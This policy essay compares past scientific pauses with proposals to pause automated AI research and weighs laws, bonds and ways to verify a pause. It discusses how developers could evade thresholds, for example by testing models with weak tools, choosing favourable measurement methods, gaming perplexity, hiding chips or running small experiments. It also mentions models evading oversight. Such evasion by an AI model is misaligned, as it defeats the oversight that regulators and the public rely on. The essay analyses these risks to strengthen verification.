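Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, but life uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation, and making such a bacterium was a favourite. The foundation then awarded a $3 million grant for work towards mirror cells, according to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*.

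Five years later, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned against creating mirror life. Its 38 authors included several of the same scientists, among them Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant. They feared that immune systems would fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators could not control them. John Glass, another author, told Ornes he had realised that much of his work over 20 years might be preparing the way for a catastrophe.

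The people working towards mirror life did not discover the danger themselves. Glass recalled that no immunologist or infectious disease specialist attended the 2019 meeting. Kevin Esvelt, who studies biotechnology risks at MIT, investigated the danger with funding from Open Philanthropy, then took his concerns to other experts. A group of scientists spent months trying to disprove the hypothesis. AI companies employ people to look for dangers in their own models, but this case is a reason to also pay outsiders with no stake in the project.

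Two of the warning's authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. They still considered self-restraint "not enough" and wanted lasting policy. Several funders have since ruled out paying for such work, UNESCO has recommended a global moratorium, and the July 2026 US policy bars federal money for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reported in September that no government had yet banned the research by law.

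Researchers have given up fairly little by stopping so far, because the authors thought mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away and chemists can continue to make individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs. Researchers find it harder to agree on mirror ribosomes, mirror versions of the cell's machinery for making proteins. Adamala would stop before anyone builds them, because the remaining steps to a living cell would be fairly straightforward. Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, wants to develop them because they could make medicines more efficiently, and he thinks a ribosome is still far from a living organism. AI companies face a similar choice about whether to stop at a fully automated researcher or at the less capable systems that would help build one.

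### The 2023 pause letter and xAI

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause in response. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, in Nevada less than two weeks before its publication. xAI made its public debut in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November.

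Musk did not clearly break a promise, because the signatories wanted all the laboratories to stop together and xAI had no model near GPT-4's level at the time. But his signing was weak evidence that he was willing to stop. He was behind, and a pause would have held back OpenAI and Google while xAI hired staff and bought chips, so he would probably have gained from it. Berg and colleagues, by contrast, were among the leaders of their field and gave up experiments they could have done that summer.

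Blue and Hogan (2024) criticise the institute for copying problematic features of Asilomar, including an invitation-only conference at which experts drew up principles. The letter also lacked some features that made the 1974 moratorium effective. It covered a much larger part of the field's work, and no funder was prepared to turn it into rules.

### What the lasting cases had in common

Four conditions seem to have helped restraint last: few people could do the work, the ban was narrow, an institution had power over the researchers, and continuing offered little private gain. The table gives a judgement on each.

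| Case | Few actors? | Narrow ban? | Institution with power? | Little private gain? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | No, the French wanted funding for nuclear power | Collapsed in about three weeks |
| Fission, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Journals | Mostly | Held |
| Recombinant DNA | Fairly | Yes | NIH | Mostly | Held until safety rules were ready |
| H5N1 | Yes | Yes | NIH, for some | Mostly | Held for a year |
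| Genome editing | No | Yes | Not internationally | No, a scientist could win fame | He Jiankui went ahead |
| Mirror life | Yes | Mostly | Research funders | Yes, for now | Holding, but nobody can build it yet |
| AI pause letter, 2023 | Fairly | No | No | No | Nobody announced a pause |
| Automated AI researchers | Fairly | Not yet | Not yet | No | Undecided |

The most encouraging condition for AI is that only a few companies can train the most capable models. Those companies also know who their main rivals are. But even fewer laboratories were studying fission neutrons in 1939, and one refusal was enough to defeat the attempt at restraint. AI companies also have more reason than Joliot did to expect a rival to continue, because several of them have said publicly that they want to build automated researchers.

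AI companies have not yet defined a ban as narrow as the one in 1974, which covered two types of experiment. A biologist could usually tell whether a project was one of them. "Stop further development" is much vaguer, and the coding agents that automate research are also products. A promise not to let any model above a stated level design or train its successor would be closer to the 1974 ban. Companies could still sell such models and use them for other work, much as chemists still make mirror molecules. But they would have to agree on how much help from a model counts as designing a successor, and a company could dispute that for months.

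No institution in AI has the position the NIH had in biology. A biologist who lost public funding often had no other source of money, while an AI company can turn to investors who want it to continue. The nearest equivalents are the suppliers of chips and data centres, because nobody can train a leading model without them. Journal editors had similar control over publication when Breit enlisted them in 1940. But the journals did not earn more when physicists published more about fission, whereas chip suppliers earn more when AI companies train larger models, and some own shares in those companies.

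The AI case differs from the earlier ones most in the private gain at stake. The flu researchers lost about a year of experiments, while a six-month pause in training could cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars. Szilard recognized a smaller version of this problem. He suggested paying young physicists extra if they withheld their results, because they had not yet made their names, and his 1939 plan would have preserved everyone's claim to a discovery. A joint pause could similarly protect AI companies' positions, since if they all stopped and restarted together, each would lose time but roughly keep its place.

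The recombinant DNA and flu researchers also tied their pauses to an event or a date. The DNA researchers were waiting for an international meeting, and the flu researchers initially paused for 60 days. A date makes it easier to agree to stop, but people may then restart because the time is up, not because the danger has gone. Both pauses gave officials time to start writing rules. OpenAI's pledge to halt at its Critical level allows work to restart once safeguards are adequate, but it sets no deadline, and no outside body is preparing to take over the decision.

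### Whether the comparison is too loose

Half a dozen cases may be too few to establish what makes restraint last. The four conditions often occur together, so nobody can tell which matters most, and historians probably remember dramatic pauses better than promises that scientists quietly dropped. AI companies also differ from laboratories in ways that the table leaves out. Unlike a dangerous virus, an automated researcher would help its makers design the next one, so a company that stopped could fall further behind each month.

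Discussing mirror life, Ornes suggests another difference, that earlier self-governance arose from the demonstrated risks of existing technologies. This is not quite right about recombinant DNA, since Berg and colleagues wrote that nobody had demonstrated the risk. They stopped on the basis of expert judgement, as AI companies would probably have to do.

The other objections are fair, and they rule out using these cases to predict how long an AI company would pause. Even so, AI companies probably need outside enforcement at least as much as the university scientists did. Those scientists had little money at stake, a narrow ban and few colleagues to persuade, yet they still relied on journals and funders to make restraint last, and AI companies have far more to gain by continuing.

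AI companies have an advantage that the scientists lacked. A chief executive can order thousands of employees to stop, while Berg could only ask his colleagues. This makes a pause easier to carry out once a company has decided on it, but it does not make the company more likely to decide on one. It also means that a single executive can order everyone to start again.

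## Turning the pledges into law

Biologists' pledges lasted partly because funders turned them into rules. Legislators could do the same for AI companies, but laws about safety policies vary in how much they demand:

- A publication rule makes a company publish a policy, whatever the policy contains.
- A compliance rule makes the company follow its policy.
- A content rule sets out what the policy must include, such as a halt at a given capability.
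- A halt power lets officials order a company to stop.

If the law only requires companies to publish their pledges and keep them, a company can comply by promising very little. A rule on what the pledges must contain prevents this, but the company may still decide for itself whether it has reached the threshold. A legal power to order a halt gives that decision to someone else.

### California and New York

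The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework on severe risks. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not require companies to set any particular threshold or to pause.

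SB 53 also requires developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. The summaries are confidential, and the law gives the office no power to stop the work.

SB 53 does not mention AI R&D automation. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A company could argue that a model does none of these things merely by doubling the pace of the company's research.

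The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million. Kaplan has since written that Anthropic used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. A company might therefore build an automated researcher that the law does not count as a frontier model.

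New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments in March that aligned it with California's law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The central duty, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, nearly matches California's, but New York requires a developer to describe its approach "in detail". Companies have 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). California's limit is $1 million per violation.

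New York may go further. Its Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the act, and Hochul has said the state could require safeguards such as an AI "kill switch", as Spangler (2026) reports in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. A bill in the New York State Senate would require regulators to set minimum standards for the content of frameworks by July 2028, several months after OpenAI hopes to have its automated AI researcher.

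The companies have supported these state laws but have been less willing to accept an automatic stop. At a New York City Council hearing in October, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google could not promise to block the release of models that had not passed independent safety tests, according to *紐約AI監管開第一槍！新安全法上路，OpenAI、Anthropic面臨嚴格審查* (張, 2026).

### The European Union

The EU AI Act has much larger penalties. Its duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine those developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, $68 billion a year, that would be about $2 billion. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine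 it for refusing.

Developers can show that they comply with the Act by signing its Code of Practice. Those that sign the Code's safety chapter agree to continue developing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This is the closest existing law comes to a rule on when developers must halt. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities developers should consider, but it sets no threshold. Each developer proposes its own criteria for acceptable risk.

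It is less clear how far the EU rules apply to a model that a company never releases, because the Act mainly governs models on the EU market. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says its risk process covers models it has released and also applies "in some cases internally", where a model might get around oversight.

### The executive order and the White House accord

Congress has passed no comparable law. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The government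 therefore already has some power to stop a release, though the order's 30-day window is of little use for a model that a company keeps for its own research.

On 29 September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally binding, but the White House was considering making it so, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026).

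### A company deletes its halt clause

Suppose a company has promised in its safety framework to halt when a model can fully automate AI research. It deletes the promise on 1 May 2027, and one of its models gains that ability on 1 June.

In California, the company must publish the change and its reasons by 31 May, one day before the model reaches the threshold. It could give as its reason that rivals would continue anyway. It must then comply with the new framework, which no longer requires a halt, so it can continue. The attorney general could act if the company misled the public, for example by still advertising the old promise, but not merely because the new policy is weaker.

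| Measure | Effect of deleting the clause | Can officials order a halt? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The company publishes the change and its reasons, then follows the weaker policy | No |
| RAISE Act | Much the same, unless regulators have set stricter rules | Not at present |
| EU AI Act and Code | The company must still find the risks acceptable, and the Commission can challenge its reasoning | They can have a model withdrawn from the EU market |
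| June 2026 executive order | None | No, though export controls have forced a withdrawal |

A real company might not even need to delete the clause. OpenAI promises in its Preparedness Framework to halt at its Critical level, but it has designated a different document, the Frontier Governance Framework, as the one California's law requires. In that document, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but it does not expressly promise to stop developing one. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework includes practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

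Anthropic also has a compliance framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. It dropped its unilateral pause pledge from the scaling policy in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, and the law did not prevent this. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said that companies would be publicly accountable for the commitments in their frameworks "or face monetary penalties", but that accountability applies only to commitments in the framework that the law covers.

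OpenAI is more open to a legal challenge in one respect. In September 2026 its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company would slow or stop unsafe development "as required per our preparedness framework". SB 53 forbids developers from making materially misleading statements anywhere about how they manage catastrophic risk. If OpenAI quietly ignored the halt while still making statements like Lehane's, California might have a case.

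Even if the clause were in the right document, the fine for breaking it would be small. A $1 million fine equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate. SB 53 does not specify how to count a continuing breach. If each day of a six-month breach were a separate violation, the maximum fine would be about $180 million, while a six-month pause might cost Anthropic $25 billion to $39 billion on the earlier estimate. The fine alone would therefore not make pausing worthwhile, although a public lawsuit could do more damage.

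### Proposals for stronger rules

OpenAI wants Congress to pass mandatory rules based on what models can do. Lehane asks for shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement (RSI) and common standards for when development should slow or stop. He also endorsed two California bills that would help create a profession of independent AI assessors. Mandatory tracking would make it harder for a company to hide that it was near a threshold. But it would restrain the company only if the law also attached consequences to the measurements, and Lehane does not specify any.

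Amodei's plan of November 2026 is more specific. It has five parts: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside each company, a speed limit on RSI, and rules to pace the frontier. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. If the risk to the public was unacceptable, the government could block the model's training, internal use or release. It could therefore stop a company from building or using an automated researcher, even one the company never sold.

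The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. During it, a company could not use a much more capable model to improve future models. Under a 60-day wait, a company that finished such a model on 1 March could sell it at once but would have to keep using the previous one for research until the end of April. Amodei thinks the law needs to draw a line somewhere between mundane uses of AI in research, such as filtering data, and full RSI.

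An earlier bill from Anthropic was weaker. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would have let evaluators work without a licence, allowed the government to block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent, and overridden some state laws. Safety advocates complained that it was weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

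Amodei's November plan differs on all three points. It calls for testing by the government or by organisations the government licenses, and for decisions on blocking to go through an administrative process. It would also leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas. This matters because SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). If Congress passed such a law in 2027, it would still be in force in March 2028.

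The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, goes much further. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A ban would apply even if a company deleted the halt clause from its own policy.

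Some of the pressure comes from AI company employees. In July, more than 1,100 of them signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter did not call for an immediate halt. Their support suggests that many of the people who would have to carry out a slowdown would accept one.

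### How much time a waiting period would buy

A 60-day wait could delay progress by more or less than 60 days, because research continues in the meantime with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse, but the delays build up over several generations. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's voluntary 14-day wait by 37 days.

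Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar figures from the AI Futures Project itself. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI R&D by about two months. Both estimates come from the same forecasting group's modelling, so their agreement is weak confirmation. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. If a rule covered only "significantly" more capable models, companies would have an incentive to improve their models in small steps.

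Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. At Gould and Bostock's ratio of 2.1 days of delay for each day of waiting, a one-year delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The wait would probably have to be longer, because the ratio was higher for the 14-day wait (2.6) than for the 60-day one. An agency would have to at least double the proposed period to gain the time Amodei wanted.

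Even so, the waiting period seems better targeted than a pause in training alone. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay of its next pretraining run pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. He would prefer a cap on the computing power companies use for AI R&D. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says companies should stop altogether and compares the 14-day wait to barely slowing a car in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

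### Three objections

Critics suspect that leading companies want rules that would protect them from competition. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's lobbying has led to accusations of regulatory capture, and Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his latest proposals were received coolly outside the company. The suspicion is reasonable for rules with high fixed costs, such as audits, which a company with $60 billion in sales can afford more easily than one with $600 million. It is less convincing for the waiting period, which would delay the leading company but might not delay a rival that is catching up with weaker models.

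Another worry is that American companies would lose to China if they slowed down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports Amodei's reply that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can restrain China in other ways, including through three bills that Amodei supports. This argument works for short delays. If the American lead were six months, a 60-day waiting period that set companies back four months would still leave them two months ahead. A slowdown of several years would be many times longer than the lead. Lifland thinks several years are necessary, and therefore wants the United States to pause first and then try very hard to negotiate an international agreement.

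It may also be too early to write the definitions into law. Anthropic has changed its threshold for AI research several times since 2024, and legislators usually cannot revise a statute that quickly. SB 53's limit of 10^26 operations already looks outdated if companies can advance the frontier with less. But this is mainly a reason not to fix numbers in statutes. California requires its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year from 2027, and Amodei would let an agency lengthen the waiting period. An agency could also update a threshold, as long as the company that wants to cross it does not have the final say.

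### Contracts, bonds and agreements among rivals

A company could put its halt clause in a contract with a supplier, a large customer or an independent charity without waiting for a law. In the example of the deleted clause, the company would then need the other party's consent to remove the promise on 1 May. The contract would be hard to enforce, because courts normally award compensation for the loss a breach has caused, and a customer who can still use the company's models may have lost nothing when the company failed to halt.

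The parties could agree on a fixed sum in advance, but American courts can refuse to enforce a sum so large that it amounts to a penalty. They might refuse to enforce a private version of the $5 billion deposit described earlier for this reason. Legislators could remove the doubt by requiring a bond. American coal-mining companies, for example, must post a bond before they dig, and lose it if they fail to restore the land.

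The bond would have to be very large to deter a company by itself. If continuing saved the company $25 billion and carried an 80% chance of losing the bond, the bond would need to be at least $31 billion. A smaller bond could work if executives also feared an accident, or if the company promised only a short delay. A 14-day wait costs much less than a six-month pause, so a modest bond might be enough to make that promise credible.

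Companies could also promise one another to stop, so that each would lose less by pausing. Lehane writes that OpenAI wants to develop standards with rival companies, with or without government support. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because competitors who agree to delay their products are restricting competition. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down an engineers' association's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the argument that competition on price would endanger public safety.

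The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to. Agreeing on shared methods for monitoring models or reporting incidents is relatively safe, since each company can still decide when to train and sell. A joint promise not to train a stronger model before a certain date is much riskier. Each company can pause on its own and publicly announce that it will, but private talks about matching one another's pauses could look like collusion.

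Congress could solve this with a narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements that a regulator approves and publishes. The Defense Production Act offers a precedent, since it gives companies an antitrust defence when they carry out government-sponsored voluntary agreements. An exemption for AI companies should cover the timing of training and internal research but not prices or customers. It should also expire unless the regulator renews it, so that rivals cannot use an old safety agreement to avoid competing.

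## How outsiders could check that a company has paused

Rival companies that agree to pause will each want evidence that the others have stopped. This evidence is hard to get because AI research happens on computers that may also be serving customers, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. An inspector would need evidence about a model's abilities and the speed of research to establish that the model has reached the threshold, and evidence about chips, experiments and staff to establish that work has stopped.

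How much an inspector can establish depends on access. METR reviewed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, and received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee and ten working days' use of the model (METR, 2026). After testing Claude Opus 5.5, also for ten working days, METR wrote that its work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" (METR, 2026). Anthropic could edit the summaries of both reviews before METR approved them.

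METR had far more access for its October assessment of Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at the company. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on computing power, headcount and AI use. A rival would probably want an evaluator to have at least this much access before believing a claim about the pace of research.

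### Evidence that a model has reached the threshold

OpenAI publishes what seems the most direct measure, the share of research tasks that AI completes unaided. But the company chooses which tasks to delegate and judges whether the agents succeeded. It could keep the figure low by giving agents only the hardest tasks.

Test scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that the start-up Intology used better software around Claude Opus 5 to raise its score from 34.1% to 44.7% on PostTrainBench, a test of how well AI can improve small models. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold could do the reverse and test its model with poor tools. OpenAI, in *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, wants evaluators to disclose the tools, methods and resources they used, which would make this easier to spot. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving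 rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that abilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure, which is a problem even for honest testers.

Staff surveys are easy to run but also easy to misread. Four of 18 respondents at Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months' work on its supporting software. METR (2026) considers such answers useful but difficult to turn into a measure of acceleration. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the share of all staff who agreed could be from about 9% to 45%. Employees may also realise that a "yes" could halt their project and lower the value of their shares.

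The amount of code a company produces is just as hard to interpret. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa uses Anthropic's eightfold increase in code output to argue that coding agents alone have more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. His argument depends on standard economic assumptions about how code contributes to research. A company could also raise or lower its code output by changing how much code its agents write for the same job.

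A controlled trial is better evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and given eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Because assignment was random, the better researchers could not have picked the better model. But the trial covered one task with a clear score, and it compared two AI models rather than AI with no AI. Outsiders would also need the company's permission to repeat it with an unreleased model.

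Outsiders can measure the pace of progress without knowing how a company works, but the result depends heavily on the method. METR's central estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times the historical rate. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling, so a company could stay below it by choosing a favourable method.

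The cause of an acceleration is even harder to establish. The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts that began in 2024, a pseudonymous writer asks whether the recent doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress is a delayed effect of the same shift. If so, the pace could have doubled without much automated research. METR instead guesses that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, but much of its evidence is secret.

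Inspectors could instead try to track better algorithms directly. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using combinations of public data and model designs from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over that period, while better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the same is true of much larger models, an inspector who looked only for new model designs could miss most of a company's progress.

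### What OpenAI's loss data revealed

Perplexity is another way of expressing pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely next tokens. In November 2026 Pachocki published the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models, tested on the company's own code. He wrote that publishing it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

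METR researchers quickly found that pretraining loss had begun to fall faster, which product announcements had not revealed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity went from falling about 2% a year to about 14% a year.

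The data do not establish that automated research caused the change. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) suggests that the sudden improvement could instead reflect a backlog of human work. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts it. To choose between these explanations, an inspector would need to know how much computing power each model used and whether people or AI systems came up with the improvements.

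Loss also doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov) studied 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as it did among the best such models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

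A company could also manipulate the measure. Ivanov points out that a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity, however capable it is. An inspector would notice that manipulation but might miss a subtler one.

Kaplan responded in December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He also explained why computing power alone is a poor guide to a model's abilities. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, so an inspector who knew the exact number of operations in a training run would still not know how capable the model was. Public estimates of the computing power used to train Claude models have also typically been too high. Loss is more informative because it reflects algorithms and data as well as computing power.

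Kaplan sees drawbacks in using loss to set the shared thresholds that OpenAI has proposed. Lorica describes two of them: companies would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train. A rival could use a limit on loss to check that a company had not built a stronger base model, but the company might still be preparing to build one.

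### Anthropic's external review

Anthropic has to get an outside review of a risk report only if it concludes that a model has crossed its AI research threshold and the public version of the report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for a review. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the missing information is important enough to meet this condition.

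Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their success should not depend entirely on AI companies continuing to hire them. Anthropic may remove trade secrets and security details from the public report, but it may redact the reviewers' copy only where necessary to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Reviewers can publicly criticise both the report and the redactions, as long as they do not reveal confidential information.

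The reviewers' opinion does not bind Anthropic's executives, and the company does not yet promise to wait for the review before deciding. It asks them to comment within 30 days of receiving the report.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much redaction can matter. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more.

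In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published this judgement on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. According to outside estimates cited by gw, a company can complete its largest kind of training run in that time.

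Anthropic told METR that its redactions to the October assessment were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Rival companies most need to believe the findings, but Anthropic most wants to hide the evidence from them, so they would have to trust the reviewer's conclusion.

### Evidence that the work has stopped

An inspector checking a pause could start with an account of every chip the company owns or rents and what each one is doing. Suppliers could confirm the rented chips from their own bills. The account would have to be nearly complete. If a company with 100,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, left out 5% of them, the missing 5,000 chips could do about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. That is below the 10^26-operation threshold in California's law, but most of the training runs behind Anthropic's 2026 models were also below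 it.

Small experiments are much harder to detect. Each training run in Patel and Han's study used at most 10^19 operations, which one of these chips could do in about seven hours. During a pause, a company could try hundreds of ideas on small models, using chips it had assigned to customers or safety research, and apply the best ones as soon as the pause ended. OpenAI's researchers easily found other uses for their chips when the company restricted Astra. Banning all small experiments would also stop most safety research, so a limit on the total computing power used for AI research would be more practical.

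Logs, such as the central ones Anthropic plans to keep, can help an inspector tell whether a chip is serving customers or training a model. A company could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents. The fingerprints would not prove that the company had logged everything, so the inspector would still have to compare the logs with the chip account. METR found gaps when it tested OpenAI's internal monitoring in October 2026, which is a reason not to rely on a company's own systems alone.

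Evaluators who work inside the company can investigate what the records leave unclear. For example, they could ask why a job labelled "safety" needed 8,000 chips, then talk to the researchers who ran it. The company has to invite them unless a law gives them a right of entry. It may be more willing to let them publish a finding about whether it has paused than one about the pace of its research, because a statement such as "no prohibited training took place this week" reveals few trade secrets.

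Employees are another source of evidence, since a project with a hundred researchers would be hard to hide. Anthropic shares unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees and accepts anonymous reports that it has broken its policy. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But the formal reports go to people within the company or on its board, so a rival might never hear of them. Automation also reduces the number of witnesses. If agents can run most of the experiments, a few people could continue the research while their colleagues believed it had stopped.

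### The least a rival would need

If two companies agree to stop on the same date, each needs to find out quickly if the other starts again, but doesn't need to know exactly how close the other was to its threshold. Clark describes *Racing to Ruin*, a model by researchers at MIT and Columbia in which two companies raise the risk of a shared disaster as they advance. If they trust each other too little, they race until the disaster happens. If monitoring is precise enough, they eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second. At moderate levels of trust, somewhat faster detection can make an early stop less likely, because a company loses less by waiting to see whether its rival stops first. To prevent this, detection has to be so fast that a company gains almost nothing by waiting.

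A rival would probably need at least four things:

- **A precise rule:** no training of models above a stated level, and a ceiling on computing power for all other AI research
- **A chip account:** every chip the company owns or rents, with suppliers confirming the numbers
- **Resident evaluators:** people acceptable to both companies, with direct access to logs and staff, who publish a weekly finding without needing the company's approval
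- **A confidential channel:** a way for employees to contact those evaluators without going through managers

The chip account would make a large training run hard to hide, and the evaluators could check whether the company had mislabelled one. Employees might know about a site or supplier missing from the account. If these checks worked, a company that restarted a large run would gain perhaps a week or two before its rival found out and resumed work. The checks would not detect a seven-hour experiment on a single chip, so each company would have to accept that the other might develop some better ideas during the pause.
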